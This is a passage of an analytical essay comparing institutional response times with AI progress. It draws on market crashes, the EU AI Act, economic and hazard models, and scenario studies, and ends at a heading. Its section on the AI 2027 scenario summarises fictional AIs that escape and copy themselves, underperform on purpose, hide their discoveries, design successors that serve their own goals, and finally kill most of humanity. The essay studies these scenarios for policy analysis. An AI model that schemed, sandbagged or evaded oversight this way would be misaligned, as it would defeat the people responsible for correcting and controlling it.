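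On 6 May 2010 the US stock market dropped sharply and recovered within minutes, without falling far enough to trigger the existing market-wide trading halts. On 10 June the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for individual large stocks. Regulators acted before they had finished interpreting the crash, and did not publish their full account of it until the end of September. They could act this early because the new rule was a limited trial and a mistaken pause would do little harm. But erroneous trades could set off the pauses, and regulators later replaced the pauses with limits on how far a price could move. Those limits began to take effect in April 2013, almost three years after the crash.

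### What made the fast responses possible

Institutions responded much faster when they already had the legal powers they needed. The SEC could approve new exchange rules, and the NIH could set conditions on grants, without waiting for a legislature. The EU had to write a law, create an AI Office and wait for member states to appoint authorities. Now that it has enforcement powers, the EU could respond much faster to the next dangerous general-purpose model, so the years it took to pass the AI Act are a poor estimate of how long enforcement will take.

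Visible harm also helps but isn't enough. Market crashes brought quick action, and the Antarctic measurements helped end a decade of argument over ozone. But the destruction of Hiroshima did not produce an agreement on nuclear weapons.

The nuclear case also shows that having few actors is not always enough to produce agreement. A small number of exchanges could agree on circuit breakers because they all benefited from calmer markets and answered to the same regulator. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other, and nobody could compel them to agree. AI resembles both cases. A regulator with the right powers has only a few leading developers to deal with in its jurisdiction, but having few actors may not help much between rival governments.

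AI has no obvious equivalent of the pump spray, either. A company that gives up a more capable model loses the product it hopes to sell. It can sometimes offer a weaker model or restrict risky uses instead, which makes narrow measures easier to adopt than a general halt.

### How much the comparison can support

The choice of start date is a judgement, and it can change the measured response time by years. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the later rules for general-purpose models. The Council added provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022, and Parliament proposed a fuller set, covering systems such as ChatGPT, in June 2023. Enforcement powers over such models took 63 months counting from the proposal, but 44 counting from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. For ozone, counting from the Antarctic report cuts the time to a signed treaty from 13 years to a little over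 two.

The choice of cases matters just as much, so an average of them would mean very little. People remember Asilomar and Montreal because they produced results, while a warning that never led to a rule has no end date and tends to be left off such lists. Even one technology can supply both fast and slow examples. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. If the table included that agreement instead of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear diplomacy would look fast.

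A longer process can also produce a better rule. If the EU had passed the AI Act quickly in its original form, the Act would have lacked the rules for general-purpose models that were added later, and it might soon have needed an amendment. CFG thinks governance is too slow, but it also warns that the Act may be premature and lock Europe into the wrong approach. Hearings, consultation and votes give people the rules would burden a chance to object, and they make it harder for a government to use an emergency as an excuse for bad rules. These benefits matter less when the harm is irreversible and imminent.

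Some experts disagree that regulation must lag behind technology. One respondent in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI governance, called this "an old argument and not universally true". In this view, rules set expectations that new technologies have to meet. That works if the rules are general enough to cover systems that don't exist yet and someone can enforce them when those systems arrive.

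### Proposed indicators of governance lag

Better measurement would start before a bill exists and continue after it passes. Liu, writing about AI in robots and other machines, proposes tracking three delays:

- **Observational lag** is the time until deployments and their effects on work become reliably visible. Its indicators are how often companies report, how old the data are when they arrive, and what share of deployments the reports cover.
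- **Institutional lag** runs from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as a regulatory review, a competition case or a retraining programme.
- **Distributive lag** runs from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected.

The table's dates for AI laws cover only part of the institutional lag. They don't show when anyone first had reliable evidence of a problem, or when help reached people who had lost income.

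Official data can miss changes in work even when it is published on time. Statistics on robot density give the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, but not which tasks the robots have taken over. In a warehouse, robots might do all the carrying while the workers keep their job titles and lose some of their hours. Liu suggests comparing the robots' operating hours with workers' hours on the affected tasks. A review might start if the robots' hours rose by more than 20% in a year while the workers' hours on those tasks fell by more than 10%.

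Liu presents those thresholds as illustrations and has not tested them. The three delays can overlap, so adding them may count the same months twice. Companies may also manipulate the figures they report. The indicators are a plan for collecting data, and nobody has yet used them to measure how fast institutions respond.

Machine-written wikis list "adaptation rates" that appear to fill this gap, but without a source or method. A modeller who needs a value for *L* is better off taking it from a case with known dates that resembles the response being modelled, and putting a wide range around it.

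## Formal models that set growth against delay

The simplest way to combine a doubling time with a response time is to calculate how much a quantity grows while people respond. Other models treat the dates of the response and the harm as uncertain, or weigh the downsides of waiting against the added safety. Their conclusions about delay differ, mostly because they include different downsides.

### Growth during the lag

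With a doubling time of *D*, the growth factor over a lag of *L* is 2^(*L*/*D*). For a lag of 36 months, slightly less than the EU AI Act needed to get from proposal to entry into force, the factor is 2^(36/*D*), with *D* in months.

| How capability grows | Doublings in 36 months | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | About 5 | About 35 |
| Doubles every 4 months | 9 | 512 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one is 10% shorter | About 22 | About 4 million |

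In the last row, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. The first *n* doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months in total. This total reaches 36 months after almost 22 doublings, when 0.9^*n* has fallen to 0.1. The curve would reach infinity at 40 months.

The accelerating curve is hard to recognise early. After one year it has produced about 10-fold growth, compared with 8-fold for a steady four-month doubling. After two years the figures are about 415-fold and 64-fold. A government that based its response on the first year's data could easily pick the wrong curve, and by the time it noticed, much of the lag would have passed.

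Acceleration also makes a faster response more valuable. With a steady four-month doubling, shortening the lag from 36 months to 32 halves the growth during the lag. On the accelerating curve, the same reduction cuts it by a factor of about 95.

### From growth to danger

None of these factors measures harm. If an AI starts with a time horizon of one hour, 512-fold growth gives it a horizon of about three months of full-time work, but that doesn't make it 512 times as dangerous. The size of the factor also depends partly on the scale used to measure progress. Nine doublings of the time horizon might correspond to a modest rise in points on a benchmark index.

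Harm can also depend on thresholds. An AI that can carry out nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack may do no more damage than one that can carry out two, but a small further gain in ability could greatly increase the damage. The damage also depends on who has access to the AI and how well its targets can defend themselves.

A modeller can separate capability from danger by using a hazard rate, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company whose hazard rate rises with the capability of its AI and falls as the company accumulates safety knowledge. If a more capable AI would double the hazard rate but safety research has halved it in the meantime, the rate stays the same even though capability has grown.

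Hazards add up over time. If *H* is the total, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 0.01 a month gives a total of 0.12 over a year, so the probability is about 11%.

Gan also separates two sources of hazard, following Nick Bostrom's distinction in *Superintelligence*. State hazard comes from having an AI of a given capability in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger AI whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on the size of the step. Slower development leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard. In Gan's model, going slower lowers the total hazard only if people use the extra time to make AI safer.

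### Whether the response comes first

Nobody knows in advance when a response will take effect or when harm will happen, so a useful number is the probability that the response comes first.

In the simplest version, the response and the harm arrive independently, at constant rates of *a* and *b* per year. The average waits are then 1/*a* and 1/*b* years. In any short interval, the chance of a response is proportional to *a* and the chance of harm to *b*, so the probability that the response comes first is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

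Suppose the average wait is three years for the response and two years for the harm. Then *a* is 1/3, *b* is 1/2, and the response comes first 40% of the time. The response can come first despite being slower on average because either date can fall well before or after its average.

If an early warning lets people begin responding *w* years before the harm becomes possible, the probability that the response comes first rises to 1 − e^(−*aw*) × *b*/(*a* + *b*). Preparing legal powers in advance instead shortens the average response time. The table shows both effects using invented values.

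| Change to the illustration | Probability that the response comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| People start responding one year before the harm becomes possible | 57% |
| Prepared powers cut the average response from three years to one | 67% |
| Both the head start and the prepared powers | 88% |
| Slower AI progress doubles the average wait for harm, to four years | 57% |

Without a head start, only the ratio of the two waits matters. Halving the average response time, to 18 months, would therefore raise the probability to 57%, just as doubling the wait for harm would. So the model can be used to compare the effects of speeding up institutions and slowing down AI, although it doesn't show which is easier.

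Assuming constant rates makes slow institutions look more likely to respond in time, because it gives even a legislature some chance of acting within weeks. If the response always takes exactly three years and the harm still arrives at its constant rate, the response comes first only 22% of the time. If the harm also arrives after exactly two years, the response never comes first.

The formula can fail completely if the two dates depend on each other. Suppose governments act only after a disaster, and always one year later. The average wait can still be two years for the harm and three for the response, but the probability that the response comes first is zero, while the formula gives 40%. The true probability can also be far higher than 40%. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten a visible warning leads to a response one month before the harm, and that in the tenth the response comes almost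 11 years after it. The response still comes a year later than the harm on average, but it comes first 90% of the time.

Historical response times are a poor input for modelling how institutions respond to warnings. US regulators approved new trading pauses five weeks after the 2010 market crash, but a modeller can't assume they would have moved as quickly on a warning alone.

A shared cause can also hide where the danger lies. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow:

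- If it is fast, the average wait for harm is one year. The average response takes four and a half years, because governments fear losing a race.
- If it is slow, harm takes three years on average and the response takes one and a half.

The overall averages are again two and three years, and the response comes first about 42% of the time. That figure combines a 67% chance when progress is slow with an 18% chance when it is fast. A planner who looked only at the overall figure would miss how badly prepared institutions were for fast progress.

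These calculations also assume that every response works once it takes effect. A law that takes effect before the harm but doesn't prevent it would still count as a success.

### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

People can also limit the damage from a new technology by using it in fewer places until they know more about it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly a society should adopt a technology that could speed up growth but may turn out to be harmful.

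Their model economy has many sectors, and each can use the old technology or the new one. The new technology might cause a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have seriously harmful uses. A disaster damages every sector that uses the new technology, in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some of those sectors cannot switch back to the old technology.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody knows at the start whether the technology will cause a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. They start with a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to 13% after ten years without one and 8% after twenty.

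A sector should switch when the extra output from one more year of using the new technology is greater than the expected cost of being stuck with it. Let *O* and *N* be a year's output with the old and the new technology, which grow at rates *g* and *h*. Let *c* be the chance per year that the disaster arrives, *k* the chance that the sector can't switch back, and *d* the damage as a multiple of *N*. With a discount rate of *ρ* (the rate at which future output loses value compared with present output), the rule in their numerical example is to switch when:

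*N* − *O* > *c* × *k* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *h*)]

The left side is this year's gain. The brackets contain the loss if the sector gets permanently stuck. In that case it gives up the old technology's output and suffers damage greater than anything the new technology produces. If the sector waits a year, it loses only that year's gain, since it can still switch later.

The growth rate of the new technology, *h*, matters most in the last term. Acemoglu and Lensman use a discount rate, *ρ*, of 4% and compare a technology that grows by 2.6% a year with one that grows by 3.8%. Dividing the yearly net loss by *ρ* − *h* multiplies it by about 71 in the first case and by 500 in the second. Faster growth thus makes the loss from getting stuck about seven times as large, because the damage grows along with the technology.

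With damages between one and five times output, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back, the rule gives these results if no disaster happens:

| Years since the start | Chance that a disaster is still to come | Sectors using a technology that grows 2.6% a year | Sectors using one that grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
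| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |

Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts earlier, because that technology overtakes the old one sooner, but then proceeds more slowly. Full adoption takes about 40 years for the slower-growing technology and almost 60 for the faster-growing one. In both cases adoption speeds up late, once a disaster has become unlikely.

The conclusion holds only if damages are large. If a sector would still be better off with the new technology after a disaster, faster growth justifies faster adoption. But if the size of the damage is uncertain, even a small chance that it is large justifies more delay.

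The adoption times also depend heavily on how soon a disaster would occur. If it came after five years on average instead of 20, the same rule would give full adoption in about 21 and 25 years. People would learn sooner whether the technology was safe, so they would have less reason to wait.

The 40- and 60-year figures don't apply directly to AI. The model only works if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, so it can't represent output that doubles every few years. It also assumes that the speed of adoption doesn't affect how soon a disaster comes or how quickly people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that using a technology in a few sectors first might teach people how to use it safely, and that faster adoption can be best if rules prevent misuse. They urge caution in interpreting their conclusions.

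Their model also covers only adoption, and it assumes the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. The result therefore supports restricting where people use AI more directly than it supports pausing training. The model does explain why companies might adopt too quickly, since a company that bears only part of the damage will switch before it is in society's interest.

### Bostrom's case for launching early

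Acemoglu and Lensman measure the harm of delay as lost output, and losing a few years of it matters little if the technology will be useful for centuries. Delay looks far worse if people are dying in the meantime and AI could save them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive today.

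His first model offers two choices: launch superintelligence now, or never. Without it, people have about 40 years left to live on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when:

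(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. The result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would raise life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation gives a limit of 33%.

The choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting while AI gets safer. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage every year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a further year reduces the risk enough to make up for the people who die in that year of ordinary causes. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

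*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*)

The current death rate *m*₀ is 1/40 a year, and *m*₁, the rate after a successful launch, is 1/1,400. The speed of safety progress is *s*, which equals −ln(1 − *f*) if the risk falls by a fraction *f* each year. If the risk is already below *p*, launching at once gives the longest life expectancy. These values follow from the formula:

| Fall in risk per year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
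|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when safety research reduces the risk at an intermediate speed. If research barely reduces the risk, waiting gains little, and people keep dying in the meantime. If it reduces the risk quickly, the work is soon done, so a short wait is enough.

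The two kinds of short wait carry very different risks. If the risk of killing everyone starts at 50%, progress of 1% a year means launching at once at that risk, while progress of 90% a year means launching after 20 months, when the risk has fallen to 1%.

Other assumptions change the waits without removing this pattern. Bostrom finds that a 3% yearly discount on future life delays the launch, because the extra centuries of life count for less. With a 50% starting risk that falls 10% a year, the discount lengthens the wait from about nine years to eleven. Waits also get longer if people value their first extra decades more than their thousandth year, and shorter if life after the launch would be much better than life now.

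### A late pause

Because safety research may not progress at a constant rate, Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, artificial general intelligence (AGI) doesn't exist, and researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. In the second, a system is ready and they can test it directly. He assumes that safety research in this second phase goes very fast for a few weeks or months, fairly fast for perhaps another year, and more slowly after that.

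For many of the values Bostrom tries, the best policy is to pause for a few months or years after AGI is ready, before launching it at scale. If the decision-maker can also reach AGI sooner, doing so is often best, because the fast safety research can then start earlier. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice to hurry follows from the assumption that researchers learn much more from the finished system. If they could learn most of what they need from weaker AI, or if the finished system were too dangerous to study, there would be less reason to hurry through the first phase.

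Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who doesn't know the starting risk and runs tests as the research proceeds. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times out of ten. One pass does little to distinguish them, but repeated failures expose a very dangerous system. The best plan is to launch sooner if the tests go well and wait longer if they don't, rather than fix a launch date in advance. This only works if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

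A late pause also depends on institutions that can act at the right moment. A government that needs three years to pass a law can't arrange a six-month pause when AGI arrives, unless it already has the powers and a plan. A leading company could pause on its own, but Bostrom notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months.

He lists many ways in which a pause could do more harm than good:

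- It could come too early and seem pointless, so that people refuse to pause later when it would help.
- Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects.
- Computing power and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- Governments could build oppressive systems to enforce it.
- A temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban.

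Bostrom's models leave all of these out. In them, a single decision-maker can choose the launch date freely, and Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

Counting only people alive today has a large effect on the result. If the risk of killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, waiting nine years and launching at a 32% risk gives the longest life expectancy, about 774 years. If people accepted a life expectancy 10% shorter, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a 16% risk. Someone who gives future generations even modest weight might prefer the longer wait. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction and future people count.

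The model also leaves out whether anyone survives to continue humanity. Bostrom notes that the risk can stand for the expected share of people who die, so the go/no-go rule gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people. In the second case, the survivors could still have children and rebuild.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives. He cares about future generations himself, and he expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey to support this. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but only for others alive now. He argues that it roughly cancels out, because older people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want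 to hurry for their parents' sake.

Häggström's other main objection is about consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. This objection concerns who may take the risk, so a calculation of average life expectancy can't settle it.

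Bostrom told some of his critics online that the 97% figure shows when launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not what level of risk is acceptable. He would not defend counting only existing people as the right view overall, but he thinks it may be part of a more complex view and is worth working out separately. He also argued that governments in practice give little weight to people who might live in the distant future.

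Häggström anticipated this kind of defence and doesn't accept it. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before the one that includes future generations. He also worries that policymakers will take the conclusions literally. The paper's disclaimers are clear, but a slogan about moving swiftly is easier to remember than the assumptions behind it.

The case for hurrying would also weaken if people could live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait for safer AI than during a ten-year wait without the treatment. He treats this as a variation on his model and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

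### When nobody knows how fast safety improves

Most of Bostrom's calculations assume that the decision-maker knows how quickly research reduces the risk. Nobody has measured this rate, and Gan examines what a regulator could promise without knowing it. The regulator wants to keep the hazard below a ceiling in every month and to meet a deadline that limits how far AI development may fall behind its full-speed schedule, so that a rival doesn't overtake.

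In Gan's example, development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more. Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times. Even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take just under three months, or 17.2 months in total, which fits within the 30 months available. But if safety research were half as productive as assumed, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and no policy could meet both the deadline and the hazard ceiling.

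The break-even point is 57% of the assumed productivity. The true requirement is somewhat higher, because the company also needs computing power to develop the AI. Gan shows that the company can keep the increase small by doing safety research first and then following the full-speed development path. If its computing power quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late can do the same capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. In the example, this approach needs at most 21% more productivity than the minimum.

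The example uses the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk and timing, not measurements. It represents the rival only as a fixed limit on delay, but a real rival might speed up or slow down in response. A regulator would also have to set both limits before finding out how productive safety research is. If the research turned out to be too weak to meet both, the regulator would have to break one.

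## How written scenarios assign a speed to institutions

A written scenario has to date every discovery, meeting and law in its story, so its writers choose a speed for institutions even if they never state it as a number. Readers can infer that speed from who learns of a problem, when they learn of it, and what they do about it. Scenarios can end badly even when governments respond quickly. In some of the worst endings, governments act within months, far faster than the EU or the US Congress has legislated on AI, but they address the wrong problem or act after the damage has become permanent.

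### Who learns what in *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional US company with a Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its models, numbered Agent-0 to Agent-5, to help build the next. The models speed up its algorithmic progress to three times the normal rate in January 2027 and about 50 times by September.

| Month in 2027 | Who learns what | What they do |
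|---|---|---|
| January | OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself and evade detection. A few dozen US officials know what it can do. | OpenBrain keeps the model for its own research. |
| February | OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to US security officials. China steals it. | The President decides against nationalising the company, tightens its security and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. |
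| May | The President sees an early Agent-3. | Officials require security clearances for OpenBrain's staff. |
| July | Outside evaluators find that a cheaper version of Agent-3 could help amateurs make a biological weapon. | OpenBrain releases it anyway, a week after giving it to them. |
| August | The White House realises that AI now does most AI research. | Officials draw up plans, including an emergency shutdown system for datacentres. |
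| September | Safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. | They circulate a memo and ask for a halt. |
| October | A whistleblower leaks the memo, and the public and US allies hear of Agent-4. | Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an oversight committee. |

US officials act several times before October, but mostly to stop China from stealing models or catching up. In August only a small group plans for an AI that escapes human control. The security measures make such a problem harder to notice, because OpenBrain fears leaks and sidelines or dismisses some staff who sympathise with AI safety.

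The British government learns even less, because OpenBrain promised to show its models to the UK's AI Safety Institute before deployment but counts only release outside the company as deployment. It can therefore use its most dangerous models internally for months without showing them to the institute.

The evidence against Agent-4 is also hard to interpret. Its copies do better on some safety research when random noise is added to the model, which suggests that they have been underperforming on purpose. Probes of the model's internal workings pick up signs of deception and takeover that the task doesn't explain. Any one of these results could be an accident. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to stop because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

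In the scenario, the White House has its committee running within a month of the leak. It can move this quickly because officials amend an existing contract and don't need a new law. The US stock-market regulator moved about as fast in 2010, for a similar reason. But algorithms in the scenario are improving 50 times faster than normal, so a month brings about four years of ordinary progress.

### One vote, two endings

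The story splits when the committee decides what to do about Agent-4. In one ending it votes 6–4 to keep using the model, and in the other 6–4 to slow down. Two members changing sides would turn one result into the other.

In the race ending, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and edits the document that describes how it should behave. The warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 still designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own aims. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November. That month China's leader offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans support talks. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President there is no reason to stop while winning, and he agrees. Nobody uses the emergency shutdown system, although people could probably still have turned Agent-5 off in December.

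The AI Futures Project describes that December as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. That leaves about three months to respond, counted from the September memo. In the scenario, AIs kill most of humanity in mid-2030. Until then, life seems to be improving, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, so a government that waited for visible harm would act more than two years too late.

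In the slowdown ending, events go as follows:

- **October 2027.** OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside safety researchers. They question isolated copies about their past work, get contradictory answers and conclude that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries. OpenBrain shuts it down and trains Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read.
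- **November.** The President uses the Defense Production Act, an existing law, to close rival US projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.
- **December.** OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent. The United States and China discuss a deal but don't reach one.
- **January 2028.** Safer-2 is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, and it has the goals its developers intended.
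- **April.** OpenBrain has a superintelligent model, Safer-4. Some of its safety researchers ask for more time and don't get it.
- **July.** The two countries agree a treaty that their AIs have negotiated, and begin replacing their AI chips with ones that can run only approved models.

For all its drama, the slowdown is short. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 instead of December 2027, a delay of about four months.

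### Why the slowdown works

Up to the vote, people in both endings have the same evidence and react at the same speed. The endings first differ in the committee's decision, which the AI Futures Project attributes to public pressure and its members' fears. But the decision leads to a good outcome only because safety research then succeeds extremely quickly. OpenBrain goes from a model that schemes against it to one it can trust in about three months.

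If that work had taken a year, the same vote might have achieved much less. OpenBrain would still have had far more computing power than DeepCent, but it would have spent most of the year using deliberately weakened models while its rival kept advancing. The value of a delay also depends on how much safer AI becomes in the meantime in Bostrom's and Gan's models.

The slowdown also requires that people can still stop Agent-4. Agent-4 barely resists when OpenBrain cuts off its shared memory, which is odd for a system good enough to run the company's cybersecurity. Perhaps it is much better at AI research than at company politics, or perhaps the committee acts before Agent-4 finds out. In a follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Veld (2026) revisits the assumption that OpenBrain could simply shut Agent-4 down.

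The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, following what its writers found most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending, which they found harder, to show how people might stay in control from the same difficult starting point. Because they chose that outcome in advance, the ending's three months of successful safety research are a poor estimate of how long such research would take.

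*AI 2027* does not present its slowdown ending as a plan. It considers the vote to slow down the better choice but rejects many of the other decisions in that ending. The same team's recommendations appear separately in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

One reason for their caution may be who makes the decisions. The institutions in the slowdown ending are fast because they are small and avoid much of the public scrutiny that slows ordinary lawmaking. By the end of 2027, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the most powerful AI in the United States, and some of the people around it fantasise about taking over the world. Congress sends money to displaced workers but has little say over the AI. When an opposition candidate later demands congressional control, the Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow.

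### The Centre for Future Generations' ten endings

*The future of AI*, by the think tank CFG, covers a wider range of possibilities, with five scenarios that each have two endings. It sorts the scenarios along two axes. The first is whether AI research done by AI drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous systems (fast) or progress levels off and leaves narrower tools (gradual). The second is whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI (centralised) or several compete (decentralised).

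"Plateau" is a gradual case. Developers run short of good training data, investors lose patience, and in 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, gambles on one last enormous training run. The endings differ in whether that run succeeds.

If it fails, AI shares collapse and the technology keeps improving in small ways. Most people have time to adapt. Cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services install better defences, and international protocols make the supply of biological materials more secure. Institutions cope well in this scenario, largely because they have time to respond.

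If the run succeeds, institutions have much less time. Four months later a company called OmniAI matches the result and publishes its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it, with protections against malicious retraining. Campaigners call for regulation, but governments see no reason to restrict free models that their public services now depend on, especially in Europe. In December 2027 a research collective breaks the protections. Uncensored copies spread, and criminals use them for a wave of automated hacking.

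In the scenario, by mid-2028 the United States, the EU and China have all banned the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has gained emergency powers. A response within about six months would be remarkably fast, given that the EU AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. These measures come too late for OmniAI's model, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Governments were warned before the model was published, when they could still have acted, but they didn't believe the warning.

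The two endings of *AI 2027* have the same technology and differ in what people decide, whereas in "Plateau" the technology develops differently and the institutions do well or badly as a result.

### When a response is only a yes or a no

CFG started with 25 factors that might shape the future of AI and narrowed them to nine, each of which is either true or false. That gives 2^9, or 512, combinations. The researchers discarded combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types of future, and then chose which to write up.

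One of the nine factors is a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, to restrict the most powerful models. In the fast case that CFG uses to illustrate its method, AI automates AI research, the United States has only a marginal lead over China, and there is no such treaty. The scenario therefore assumes from the start that institutions have failed. The factor is also set only to yes or no, so a treaty that takes two years to agree and one that takes ten are treated the same until someone writes the narrative.

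Two of the factors that CFG left out could have started a response. One is a public backlash in which more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens want to shut AI progress down. The other is a leading company crossing a danger threshold in its own safety policy without the required protections. CFG left these out because they act mainly through other factors, and omitting them keeps the number of combinations manageable. But public pressure helps sway the committee in *AI 2027*, and scenarios that don't treat it as a separate factor are less useful for studying how a response begins.

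The ten endings also do not show which futures are likely. CFG dropped the case in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse is more relevant to policymakers. It states explicitly that it did not drop the case for being improbable. The number of endings with disasters therefore reflects CFG's editorial choices.

The technique is called morphological analysis, and CFG notes that the UK government also used it for its 2030 AI scenarios. It suits officials who want to test a policy against very different worlds. A story with dates would be more informative for someone who needs to know whether a regulator has three weeks or three months, provided there is some reason to believe the dates.

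### What tabletop exercises add

A writer who knows how a story ends can have every character act just in time or just too late. The writer gives up some of that control in a tabletop exercise, where participants play presidents, officials and company executives and decide what to do as the situation changes, usually under time pressure. They may freeze, misread a warning or discover that nobody in the room has the authority to shut down a datacentre.

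The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 such exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. To run them, its researchers had to be much more concrete than people usually are about these questions.

A tabletop exercise also has a speed built into it. If each turn represents three months, a player can't respond to a warning in three weeks. The organiser also decides what each move achieves, and can make a shutdown order work at once or get stuck in court. Players have no company or career at stake, so they may stop a profitable project more readily than a real executive would.

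The AI Futures Project doesn't report how often players in the same position as the voters in *AI 2027* chose to slow down, which would be the most useful result for assessing that vote. The exercises therefore support the claim that people could vote either way, but they don't show how likely each vote is.

### Detail makes a story less likely

In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says that vague claims are more likely to come true, but that working things out in detail produces specific hypotheses people can examine, even if a particular one is unlikely.

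If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has an 11% chance. With 20 steps the chance falls to about 1%. Yet readers tend to feel that added steps make a story more likely. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a breakdown in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those asked about a breakdown together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those asked about a breakdown alone, although two events can't be more likely together than either is by itself.

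Some details of a scenario hardly matter, such as whether a real warning reaches the public through the *New York Times*, but the pace of progress matters a great deal. The AI Futures Project thought that events during 2027 could plausibly move up to about five times slower or faster than in its story. If the response window changed in proportion, its three months could become 15 months or less than three weeks. A state legislature as quick as California's might respond in time if it had 15 months, but in less than three weeks only people who already had the power to act could do anything.

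Scenario writers can also overlook that defenders can improve too. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) republishes a reply by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin objects that in the AI 2027 scenario, the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were.

The race ending is vulnerable to this objection. In it, medicine can cure most diseases, yet a dozen engineered pathogens still spread unnoticed through major cities and kill almost everyone. The story's explanation is that by 2030 hostile AIs have captured governments and run much of the economy, so they could keep people defenceless. That doesn't cover 2027 and early 2028, when people still control many weaker models and could use them to find software flaws or prepare for an epidemic. How much this would help depends partly on how quickly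 people can install new defences, which is another response time the story has to assume.

### Grading the 2025 predictions

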